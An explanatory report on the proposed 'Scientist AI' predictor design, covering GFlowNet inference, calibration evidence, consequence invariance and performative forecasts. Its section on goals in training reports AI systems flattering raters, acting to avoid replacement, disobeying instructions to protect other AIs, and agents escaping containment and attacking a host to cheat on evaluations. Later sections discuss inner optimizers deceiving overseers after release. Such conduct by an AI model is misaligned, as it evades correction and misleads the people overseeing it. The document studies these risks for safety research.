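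Amortized inference does most of the computation during training. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains neural networks on simulated data to produce posteriors quickly later. *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026) uses the same approach for data from movement sensors. With the coins, a program would repeatedly draw a coin from the box, toss it three times, show the network the tosses and grade its probability that the coin is two-headed. In 16 typical runs, all eight two-headed coins give three heads, and so does one of the eight fair coins. Eight of the nine runs with three heads therefore involve a two-headed coin, so the network scores best by answering 8/9. A proper scoring rule now leads to the posterior because the simulator supplies as many examples as the developer wants, in the proportions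 given by the prior.

Most networks of this kind work only for the statistical model they were trained on. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) introduces a network that also takes as input a description of the prior and of how the data arise. Once trained, this single network could handle different models. Its posteriors were competitive with those of slower methods and took much less computation when used. The Scientist AI needs this flexibility because its predictor has to answer questions about many subjects. But the network describes its posterior with a Gaussian, a bell curve with one peak. If the evidence leaves two theories plausible, one that a chemical is toxic at 1 milligram and another that it is toxic only at 100, a single bell curve either ignores one theory or puts its peak at a dose that neither supports.

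Simulating from the prior also works badly when the prior covers every theory that a program can express. Almost all theories drawn at random would generate data that look nothing like the actual records, so the network would train mostly on irrelevant data. The developer needs a method that starts with the real dataset and searches for theories that explain it.

### Generative flow networks

For this step, the proponents have looked mainly to generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio helped to develop. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced them for tasks in which a researcher wants a varied set of good candidates rather than only the best one. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and is trained to make the chance of producing each finished object proportional to a reward. If the objects are theories and the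 reward is a theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data given that theory, the network produces each theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

For example, fish are dying in a lake, and a biologist considers three theories: pesticide, low oxygen, or both together. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives them weights of 3, 1 and 4. The network starts with an empty theory and adds one cause. It then either stops or adds the other cause, so it can reach "both" by two routes. The method treats these weights as water running through pipes from the empty theory to the finished ones. The amount that leaves the system at each finished theory must equal that theory's reward, and at every state along the way the flow in must equal the flow out. One set of flows that satisfies these conditions is:

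| State | Flow in | Flow out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty theory | 8 (the source) | 5 to "pesticide", 3 to "low oxygen" |
| Pesticide | 5 | 3 stops here, 2 goes on to "both" |
| Low oxygen | 3 | 1 stops here, 2 goes on to "both" |
| Both | 2 + 2 | 4 stops here |

The network chooses each move with a probability proportional to that move's flow. It finishes with "pesticide" in 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8 of cases and with "low oxygen" in 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8. It can reach "both" by two routes, and does so in 5/8 × 2/5 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/2 of cases. These are the posterior probabilities, in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4. A method that treated each route as a separate theory would count "both" twice.

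In practice nobody knows the flows, so a neural network estimates them and training penalizes any imbalance. If the network estimates a flow of 6 into "pesticide" and 5 out of it, the next update narrows the gap. Once every state balances and the flow out of every finished theory equals its reward, the network samples from the posterior. The total flow of 8 is the sum over all theories, which would take too much computation to calculate directly. The training loss can therefore be zero only at the posterior, even though nobody has computed it, and this is the main reason to think that J is achievable in principle.

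The guarantee holds only if the loss is zero at every state, but training visits only some of them. Suppose a virus would explain the dead fish far better than the other theories, with a weight of 92. The correct posterior probability of "both" is then 4/100, not 1/2. If training never tries the virus, the other states can still balance, and the network gives "both" a probability of 50% with a measured error of zero. The proponents acknowledge this difficulty and suggest supplying the training process with every theory that scientists have already proposed. That would ensure a known virus is included, but not an unknown one.

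Early work tested the method on small causal problems. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Deleu and colleagues used a neural network to build causal graphs one arrow at a time. With five variables, they could list every possible graph and compare the network's samples with the exact posterior. They also tested the method on simulated problems with 20 variables. Bengio and colleagues cite this work as an early implementation of their approach.

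*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu et al., 2024) applied GFlowNet training to reasoning in words. It treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable, and fine-tuned a language model to sample chains in proportion to the joint probability the original model assigned to the chain and the answer. This is close to what the Explainer would have to do. But the posterior is the original model's own, so if it assigns a high probability to a fallacious argument, perfect training would reproduce the fallacy at the same rate.

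More recent work has extended the method and exposed some of its limits. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) uses it to sample varied paths through a graph, so that one request can lead to different images. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) examines a weakness of samplers that choose each step using only the current partial object, as in the lake example, and proposes letting the choice depend on the whole path so far. This weakness matters to the Scientist AI because its theories would also be discrete objects assembled from many parts.

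None of this work comes near the scale of a leading language model. The proponents conceded in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on specialized theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate. None of the three publications on LawZero's research page reports a trained predictor.

### How well calibrated language models are

Most of the evidence on whether large neural networks can state sensible probabilities about a wide range of subjects comes from language models, although developers do not train them to match a posterior. Researchers usually report two measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event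 Forecasting*, 2026). To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities, find the gap between each group's average forecast and how often the events happened, and average these gaps.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score. The two measures can even rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Another, who says 80% for each event that will happen and 20% for each that will not, has a better Brier score of 0.04 but a calibration error of 20 percentage points, because his "80%" events always happen and his "20%" events never do. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports both measures because a good Brier score does not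 show whether events given a probability of 80%, for example, happen about 80% of the time. A guardrail that compares a probability with a fixed limit needs calibrated probabilities.

Language models showed promising calibration several years ago on questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning from human ratings. The model's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from less than one percentage point to about seven. So learning to predict text had given the model good probabilities on these questions, but training it to please raters made them worse.

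Such questions are a flawed test because their answers may appear in the training data. Questions about future events avoid this problem, but researchers would have to wait for the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* instead uses questions set at a past date, after the models' training data end, and restricts the agents' research to an archive. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The official release of 13 August gives the answer.

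Another approach takes its questions from betting markets. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the site Polymarket and has models answer them without looking anything up. It compares their answers with a baseline forecast based only on how often such events happen. It also warns that Brier scores can differ between topics even when calibration doesn't, because some topics are harder to predict.

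Reinforcement learning can improve calibration when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different proper scoring rules and tested them on 965 forecasting questions kept out of training. Every version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model. The improvement in Brier score was significant at the 1% level for four of the five rules named in the results, including the logarithmic and Brier scores, and at the 5% level for the fifth. The logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error. The model maximized its expected reward by stating its actual estimate, whereas GPT-4 was rewarded for answers its raters liked. These results support the choice of objective in the Scientist AI design, although good scores on settled questions do not show what else such training teaches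 a model.

Absolute accuracy is less impressive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked models which of two research ideas would turn out better. Before fine-tuning, the models' Brier scores were about 0.25 to 0.26, no better than answering 50% every time. Fine-tuning lowered them to between 0.16 and 0.21. The model with the best overall calibration still had a calibration error of 0.146, so its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. These were small models, with 8 billion parameters, and the task was hard, so the leading models of 2026 may do better. But a guardrail with a 1% limit needs far greater precision at low probabilities, where forecasting tests provide the least evidence. If a model gives each of 50 events a probability of 0.1% and their true frequency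 is 1%, there is still about a 60% chance that none of them happens and the model appears to be right.

The range of topics also limits the evidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses people's forecasts on prediction platforms to correct a model's confidence, and it lists the platforms' bias toward politics and economics as a limitation. A guardrail would be used for questions about laboratory procedures or computer code, which few people bet on.

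### From average calibration to single answers

Even perfect calibration would not guarantee that any single answer is accurate. Suppose the evidence supports 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but she is wrong by 20 percentage points every day. The requirement on J is much stricter, because the predictor has to match the posterior on each query.

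Even the exact posterior can fail a calibration test if the prior was poor or the data were misleading. When a predictor does badly on forecasting questions, researchers therefore can't tell from the score whether the network approximated the posterior poorly or the posterior itself was inaccurate. To measure the network's error directly, they need problems small enough to calculate the posterior exactly, such as Deleu and colleagues' graphs with five variables. That calculation isn't possible for a theory of the whole economy.

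A model's probabilities for some statements can never be scored. Bengio and colleagues call a variable observable if someone could record it directly or deduce it from what people can record. They class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. Whether a factory's emissions exceeded a limit in March is observable, but a forecast of whether its manager meant to deceive the inspectors can never be checked against the answer. A leaked email would be evidence about the manager's intention, but a model could be graded only on whether it predicted the email.

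Guardrails have a similar problem even when harms are observable. If a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so a guardrail that blocks thousands of harmless actions would leave little evidence of its mistakes.

The interval questions that Bengio proposed give the predictor a definite target even for things no one can observe, such as the manager's intention. The prior and the data determine whether the posterior probability that the manager meant to deceive is below 20%. But checking the predictor's answer requires the same intractable sum that made approximation necessary, so in practice the developer cannot measure how far the predictor is from the target.

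### What the accuracy argument proves

The main accuracy result of the 2026 paper concerns confident errors, which are defined using a tolerance, ρ. If ρ is 10%, the predictor makes a confident error when it gives a probability above 95% while the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% while the posterior is above 10%. In every confident error, the predictor's probability therefore differs from the posterior by more than 5 percentage points.

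Bengio and colleagues then assume that training makes the predictor converge to the posterior on the queries the system will face in use. More exactly, they assume that the share of queries on which the predictor misses the posterior by more than some margin shrinks to zero as training continues, and that the margin does too. Once the margin is below 5 percentage points, every confident error misses the posterior by more than the margin, so the share of confident errors must also shrink to zero. The same argument works for any tolerance above zero.

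The proof is correct and short, but nearly all of its content comes from the assumption. The requirement on J determines where the minimum lies but doesn't guarantee the assumption, because training may not reach that minimum. A real network may be too small to represent the posterior, or may settle at a point where no small adjustment lowers J. J is also an average over training queries, whereas the assumption concerns queries in use. Suppose the average squared error in training is 0.0001. At most 1% of training queries can then have an error above 10 percentage points, because 0.01 × 0.1² already equals 0.0001. If those queries come up 100 times as often in use, they could make up nearly all the queries the predictor receives. An agent searching for actions whose risk its guardrail underestimates would shift the queries in this way.

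For the posterior to match the world, the class of theories must also include at least one correct causal model, which Bengio and colleagues define as a theory that yields the true probabilities when the prior is conditioned on it. They argue that this is plausible because their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which is widely accepted in computer science, such programs can express any procedure that a computer could carry out, so the class should include every known scientific theory.

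This makes it likely that the class contains a good theory, but a predictor may not be able to use it. The equations of quantum mechanics are short, yet solving them exactly for a large molecule takes so much computation that chemists rely on approximate rules. A predictor with limited computation would also have to use approximate theories. These would be strictly false, and an exact posterior would reject them given enough data. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect several overlapping theories, such as physics and chemistry, to remain in use. But their convergence argument applies in the limit of unlimited computation, and does not specify which mixture of approximate theories a finite predictor will use.

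The dataset must also be informative. As it grows, it must reveal as much about the correct theory as all observable facts together could. Adding a billion restaurant reviews a year would not meet this condition for questions about deep-sea chemistry. Bengio and colleagues consider observable statements whose truth follows from the data. They prove that with informative data, a correct theory and converging training, the predictor's error rate on these statements approaches that of an ideal Bayesian with unlimited data as data and computation both grow. The error need not fall steadily as they do.

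### Doubts about feasibility

The most direct objection is that exact inference is intractable, the data are finite, and an approximation may be wrong where it matters. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees are explicitly asymptotic, as is common in learning theory, and that a cautious system can allow for error before it reaches that limit. If the predictor's error is at most δ, the guardrail can subtract δ from its risk threshold. With a threshold of 1% and an error of at most 0.4 percentage points, it would allow only actions whose estimated risk is below 0.6%. When uncertainty is large, the system should abstain.

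This reply is sound if someone knows δ. A margin of 1 percentage point would block every action under a 1% limit, so the developer can't just choose a very large margin. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work and suggest training a separate estimator of the error. The lake example shows why that is difficult. If training never covered the virus, the network shows no imbalance and gives no other internal sign of error, so an estimator that relied on the training loss would report a small δ just when the answer was most wrong. To measure how serious this is, researchers could hide the best theories from training on small problems and check whether the estimated error grows.

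Other critics argue that the method fails in theory, because data alone cannot reveal causes. People who take a certain vitamin may live longer because the vitamin helps, or because people who take vitamins tend to be careful about their health. If both theories predict the same records, more records will not change their relative probabilities. On this view, a system has to act on the world to learn how the world works, and the Scientist AI's training does not let it act.

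The premise is correct, but the predictor can learn from experiments that others have run. Suppose the two theories start at 50% each and the dataset includes a report of a randomized trial in which the vitamin made no difference. If that result had a 5% chance under "the vitamin helps" and a 95% chance under "careful people take it", the probability that the vitamin helps falls to 5%. The scientific literature reports many such interventions. Bengio and colleagues also build in some causal assumptions by excluding theories in which effects come before their causes and requiring the same mechanisms to govern past and future events. Their design trains the predictor on questions about interventions as well as correlations. Where nobody has run the relevant experiment, an honest predictor would stay at 50%, and people or a scaffold would have to run it. The objection is therefore strongest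 as a prediction about speed, because a system that must wait for others to experiment may learn more slowly than one that experiments for itself.

Critics have also doubted that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, which researchers have been trying to do for decades. The 2026 design largely avoids this problem because its statements are in ordinary language, but it therefore depends on the predictor learning what the statements mean, and the predictor's interpretation could drift from the intended meaning.

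Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way need not be much weaker than ordinary language models, since it could use the same architectures, data and computation. They describe a construction that recovers next-word prediction from probabilities of statements. For a document that begins "The capital of France is", the probability of the statement that the next word is "Paris" is the probability that a language model would give to that word. A predictor that succeeded at its own task would therefore retain the information needed for the language model's task. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement that they have not verified empirically.

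The proponents also see a possible advantage over ordinary training. A language model's accuracy depends on a limited supply of text, whereas a system that has learned a good set of theories can use them to generate as many practice problems as its computers allow. They cite Go, whose rules fit on about a page, although playing well requires a large network. Programs became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. But programmers supplied the rules, and the proponents acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system had to learn the rules from data.

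## Keeping goals out of the training process

Even with the right data and a suitable measure of error, training could produce a network that pursues goals nobody asked for. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), traces such goals in today's systems to both stages of their training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate human writing and picks up the writers' goals. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through problems, carry out tasks with software tools and behave in ways that human raters approve of. After training, the network behaves as if it were still being rewarded. Pleasing raters is also a vague goal, which a model can achieve by flattering or deceiving them.

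As evidence, Bengio cites sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which follows from raters' preference for agreeable answers. Some models have also acted to avoid replacement by a newer version, although nobody gave them survival as a goal. Either stage of training could explain this, because self-preservation is a common theme in human writing and staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. He also cites incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated cyber attacks that nobody had requested. In July, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed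 mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that the behaviour came more from training on rewards than from imitating human writing.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Rob Wiblin, questioned Bengio's emphasis on imitation. He thought trouble was more likely to start with companies' enormous efforts to make models proactive agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both, and cited "peer-preservation", in which models disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He argued that people protect others like themselves, whereas it is unclear how an AI would benefit. But reward-seeking could also explain the behaviour, which weakens this evidence for imitation. Bengio himself argued in September that reward-seeking agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate, and such an agent may gain by keeping a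 useful partner running. Comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning would better separate the two explanations.

Bengio's own group has also described imitation differently over time. In 2025, it wrote that a language model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. In 2026, it wrote that learning to imitate people plausibly leads to imitating their drives. Both statements can be true, because a model may have no preference of its own among outcomes and still write, in a particular conversation, what a person desperate to survive would write. If the model also controls software, it may make little practical difference whether the drive is its own or imitated.

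Bengio concedes that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail, but he argues for an alternative because even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high. His alternative is meant to deal with imitation through contextualization, and with reward through a property called consequence invariance.

### The informal rule

Under the informal rule, nothing in training may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have after deployment. The rule covers the error measure J, the updates to the network and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. It applies to effects that have already happened, effects the model predicts and effects the developers want.

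A developer could easily break the rule by accident when choosing a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints fit the data equally well, but one skews its forecasts in ways that lead people to make them come true. A developer who releases all ten for a month and keeps the one with the best record will probably keep that one. The chance of getting a predictor that influences people has then risen from 10% to near certainty through a single selection. Under the rule, the developer may compare checkpoints only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset.

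In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that training must exclude two-way interaction with the world, such as updating the model on errors it makes after release. It must also exclude rewards for the anticipated effects of the model's forecasts. Otherwise, a model that can predict how engineers would respond to its forecasts might learn to bias them so that the engineers give it more computing power, which would reduce its later errors.

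The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as whether publishing a recipe for a toxin would lead to deaths. Training penalizes it for giving a probability above or below the posterior, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone dies.

Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective that would follow the rule:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

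J_past scores the predictor's explanations of the dataset D, and J_future scores whether its forecasts follow from those explanations. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the term in brackets is treated as fixed when calculating an update. Suppose the predictor gives a 60% probability that a bank's loans are sound, but its forecasts for the bank would make sense only if that figure were 90%. Without the stop-gradient, training could remove the mismatch by raising the 60%, changing a belief about the past to suit a forecast. The stop-gradient prevents this by allowing only the forecasts to change. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this construction also satisfies their formal definition.

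### Relabelling the future

An auditor can check much of the informal rule by reading the training code, but a preference could also enter through a side effect that isn't written in the code. The formal definition is meant to cover such cases. It develops an idea from the 2025 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues described a goal as something that breaks a symmetry between otherwise equal outcomes.

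Take a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Exchange the labels "heads" and "tails" in every description of the future and leave the past alone. The relabelled futures have the same prior probabilities as before. Bengio and colleagues consider every relabelling σ that preserves the past and the prior in this way, and they define invariance for a predictor, an objective and a training process:

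- Predictor: Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)
- Objective: J(Q) = J(σQ)
- Training: ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here σy is the relabelled version of statement y, and σQ is the predictor that answers each question the way Q answers the relabelled question. The last line requires training to move from one predictor to another with the same probability, ν, as it moves between their relabelled versions.

An invariant predictor has to give heads and tails a probability of 50% each. A predictor that gives heads 70% is not invariant, but an invariant objective must penalize it as much as a predictor that gives tails 70%. If the penalty for favouring heads were smaller, training would contain a preference for heads. Bengio and colleagues require only the objective and the training process to be invariant, because a newly initialized network gives arbitrary answers and will almost certainly treat heads and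 tails differently.

The exact posterior is invariant under relabelling. It equals P₀(x, y, D) / P₀(x, D), where P₀ is the prior. Relabelling leaves the data alone and preserves prior probabilities, so it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. But invariance does not show that a predictor is accurate, since one that answers 50% to every question is also invariant.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective cannot reward a favoured outcome and remain invariant when the outcome labels are exchanged. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores one of them higher because deploying it makes heads more likely. If the labels are exchanged, that objective should prefer the other predictor. An invariant objective must leave the scores unchanged, so it cannot contain the preference. This argument covers the standard way of breaking the informal rule, but the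 exact relation between the rule and the definition remains open.

### A random walk

In the paper's main example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability that the marker will move right. If this forecast is between 25% and 75%, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. A lower forecast makes the probability 25%, and a higher one makes it 75%. Every forecast within the range is therefore correct, so the predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them.

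To bring the marker to 10, the predictor would forecast 75% for "right" when the marker is below 10 and 25% when it is above. The relabellings permitted in this example include swapping left and right, which turns position 4 into −4. An invariant predictor's forecasts for "right" at mirrored positions, such as 4 and −4, must therefore add up to 100%, and its forecast at 0 must be 50%.

| Position | Forecast of "right" when steering to 10 | Forecast of "right" when steering to 0 |
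|---|---|---|
| −12 | 75% | 75% |
| −4 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 12 | 25% | 25% |

Steering to 10 breaks the condition at 0, and also at 4 and −4, where the forecasts add up to 150%. Steering to 0 satisfies the condition everywhere, so the definition doesn't exclude it, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

The definition also permits a predictor that pushes the marker outward, toward 10 when it is on the right and toward −10 when it is on the left. With forecasts of 75% and 25%, the marker would reach one of these points after 18.5 steps on average, compared with 100 for an unbiased walk, and it would reach 10 first in half of all runs. If only position 10 is harmful, this invariant predictor makes the harm happen much sooner. So invariance prevents a predictor from favouring an outcome over its mirror image, but not from making both more likely.

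The protection is stronger when the positions form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and chance sets the starting point after deployment. Any position can then be relabelled as any other, so an invariant predictor can't aim for a particular one. In general, the protection grows with the number of distinct alternatives that relabelling can turn an outcome into, counting only those the predictor's queries can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

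The framework always has some symmetries, because it represents future chance as fair coin flips, and flipping any set of those coins is a permitted relabelling. But few of the outcomes people care about have an exact symmetric counterpart. Exchanging "the reactor melts down" with "the reactor does not melt down" would change the probabilities of everything connected with the reactor, so it is not permitted. If the past already determines an event, no permitted relabelling can turn it into a different event, so the definition does not constrain it.

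Invariance also depends on the prior. Left and right are interchangeable in the example only because the prior assigns equal probability to all possible deployed forecasts. If it instead assigned probability 1 to the deployed forecasts steering the marker to 10, those forecasts would be the exact posterior, and steering to 10 would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies will be sensitive to the prior. A developer therefore has to show separately that the prior is neutral.

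Bengio and colleagues also describe invariant training as a strong requirement that is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, because a tester can demonstrate a violation only by finding a relabelling that moves the relevant events. They say they may eventually want to relax it. They expect that a developer could write an objective that has the property by definition, for example by making relabelled questions appear equally often in training. A real network would probably still break the condition in small ways. For example, it may learn about heads faster if heads appear more often than tails in its data. Whether these violations matter depends on how much they favour harmful predictors, which invariance does not measure.

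### Forecasts that change what they predict

The random walk is an artificial case of a common problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a regulator publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the published figure is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, many customers withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Only published figures of 10% and 90% match the chance of a run after customers react.

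Both forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score, −0.325, and the evidence about the bank favours neither. A predictor that had to name a single figure could therefore choose either, and a hidden preference could determine which. Grading it on outcomes would be worse, because it would then score better by making events more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues take this choice away from the predictor by making the published figure part of the question. In the notation of causal models, do(publish 10%) means that someone sets the published figure to 10% regardless of the evidence. The predictor then answers several questions, each of which has one correct answer:

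- P(run | do(publish 10%)) = 10%
- P(run | do(publish 30%)) = 10%
- P(run | do(publish 90%)) = 90%

This differs from learning that a regulator has published a forecast. A regulator who announces a 90% chance of a run has probably seen bad loans, so the announcement is evidence about the bank's past, unlike a figure that someone sets arbitrarily. Under do(publish 90%), the probability that the bank made bad loans must stay the same, and only the probabilities of later events may change. To teach the predictor this difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They also require that no training signal pass back through the published figure, so that the predictor can't reduce its error by changing what people read.

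The scaffold then searches for a forecast that the predictor would still give if that forecast were published. It finds two, 10% and 90%, and chooses between them by a rule that auditors can read, such as "prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm". Under that rule, it publishes 10%. The system as a whole now influences whether there is a run, but it does so through a rule that people wrote.

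Sometimes no figure is consistent. Suppose the bank neglects precautions if the forecast is below 50%, which makes a run 80% likely, but receives emergency loans if the forecast is 50% or more, which reduce the chance to 20%. Any forecast the regulator publishes will then be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose the figure closest to being consistent. Here that is 50%, which is still wrong by 30 percentage points, so withholding the forecast may be better.

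In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. In the original bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast. The question again has only one answer, 20%, but publishing it reduces the chance to 10%, so the forecast no longer describes the actual world. The 2026 method can keep published forecasts accurate, but it gives whoever writes the scaffold's rules some power over events.

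The method also relies on honest answers to the separate questions. If the predictor wrongly reported a 60% chance of a run for every published figure below 50%, the scaffold would find that 90% was the only consistent forecast and publish it. The predictor would have caused the run without choosing the published figure. Training penalizes these errors and gives no reward for the run, so a predictor that made them on purpose would need a goal from somewhere else.

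### Goals that arise without a reward

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described one way a network could acquire goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself be an inner optimizer, which carries out a search guided by its own objective. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who pursue many other things. An inner optimizer could score well throughout training, either because its objective happened to agree with the developers' or because good scores helped it pursue that objective, and then behave differently after release.

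A capable predictor probably does some internal search. To forecast a chess grandmaster's next move, for example, a network may have to look for good moves. That search stops once the question is answered. The concern is an objective that influences answers to many unrelated questions.

Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer can't change any answer at the exact minimum of J. Before training reaches that point, a harmful inner optimizer would have to make many coordinated errors on questions about harm, and they argue that networks with this pattern of errors are rare. They also require that a substantial share of the training questions be about safety. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't use notes to carry a plan from one query to the next.

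The lack of memory offers limited protection, because a goal stored in the network's weights is present at every query, and copies with the same weights can follow the same policy without communicating. The design helps more by defining the posterior for questions about the future as well as the past. If developers find a workable J, they can train the predictor on questions that look exactly like those it will receive after release. A network whose answer depends only on the query would then have to answer them the same way in both settings, so an inner optimizer could misbehave only on queries that training had not covered. There would still be a great many of these, and a date or a user's message in a query might be enough to identify it as real.

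A goal could also develop in the search for explanations. The 2025 paper proposed using extra computation on a question to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. This gives the search an aim, and the explanations it finds depend on how developers define that aim. In the earlier drug example, the answer was about 0.67 when the possibility that the sponsor hides failed trials was ignored, and about 0.40 when it was considered. The first answer looks more certain because it is further from 0.5. A search rewarded for confident answers would therefore learn to leave out the sponsor's conduct. Developers have to reward explanations that bring the estimate closer to the posterior, even if the answer becomes less decisive.

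Bengio and colleagues apply this principle to tools, such as databases and simulations. A learned component that chooses tools should judge a call by whether it improves J, not by its effects on the world. The system may use a tool only to reduce the error on the current question, and any document it retrieves must go through contextualization first. With these limits, the search can be as persistent as a proof-search program and still have no incentive to affect anything outside the calculation. The same principle would have to apply to explanations that people read. If developers trained the Explainer on readers' ratings, they would reward whatever readers found persuasive, which is the kind of incentive the design is supposed to remove.

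### Predicting agents and being one

The Scientist AI has to predict agents well, including deceptive ones, so a critic may doubt that it can avoid becoming an agent itself. There is some evidence, however, of a trade-off between predicting and acting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained on human ratings became worse at predicting the next word in arbitrary documents. Li and colleagues suggest that these models follow an implicit blueprint to write long, coherent answers. Certain phrases recur across a model's answers to the same prompt, and the model becomes less able to produce documents that lack them. Committing to one course in this way helps an agent, but a predictor has to keep track of everything that might happen. Li and colleagues think the trade-off may be fundamental.

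The influence in the other direction is more worrying. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how computer environments respond to commands, and the model then performed better as an agent. Its accuracy in predicting responses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In a mail server task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing one setting would not work on its own, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults that setting, so the model chose a different fix. Before the training, it had predicted the server's response incorrectly.

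A better predictor therefore makes a more capable agent once it is prompted for actions. In this experiment, the tasks supplied the goals and the surrounding software carried out the commands. The result suggests that someone who obtained a very good predictor would need to build little else to turn it into an agent. It doesn't show that a predictor will start to act without such goals and software.

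*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler problem with using a language model purely as a predictor, for instance by asking it to continue a research paper dated several years in the future. If the model assigns a high probability to an AI system having written the paper, an accurate continuation is what that system would write. A deceptive system might write a plausible paper with a hidden flaw, and the predictor would produce the same kind of paper without having any goal of its own.

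The Scientist AI's factual wording addresses this case because a user can ask whether a proposed safety method works instead of what a future paper will say about it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can contain detailed models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, and that giving weight to the possibility of such agents should raise its estimates of harm.

Besides answering factual questions, the predictor can estimate which word a given author will write next. A program that repeatedly chose words according to those probabilities would produce a full text as that author would write it. If the author were a manipulative AI, readers would face the same manipulation. The predictor's answers would all be honest, so the software around the predictor would have to prevent this use or check each passage before releasing it.

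### Existing models and later data

Starting from an existing language model would require much less training, but the network might keep the habits that the design is meant to avoid. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that training from scratch removes both the risks of reinforcement learning and the tendency to imitate people. Another reason to train from scratch is that the mathematical argument that dangerous predictors are rare begins with random networks, which can't carry out complicated plans. If a language model already deceives its evaluators, further training might correct its answers to the training questions but leave the deception in place elsewhere.

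LawZero plans to build an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch. When Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested building a rough version soon, Bengio agreed, saying that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it but that it would probably be fine as a guardrail. Good results from the prototype would be weak evidence that training from scratch keeps goals out, and bad results might be due to the original model.

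Even a predictor trained from scratch will eventually need new data, and by then its forecasts may have changed the world. Suppose it forecasts that shops on a certain street will fail. Lenders read the forecast and refuse credit, and the shops close. Bengio and colleagues would exclude the closures from the current training run but allow them into the dataset for a later one, as ordinary contextualized records. The current predictor gains nothing by shaping its successor's data, because its own training never uses that data.

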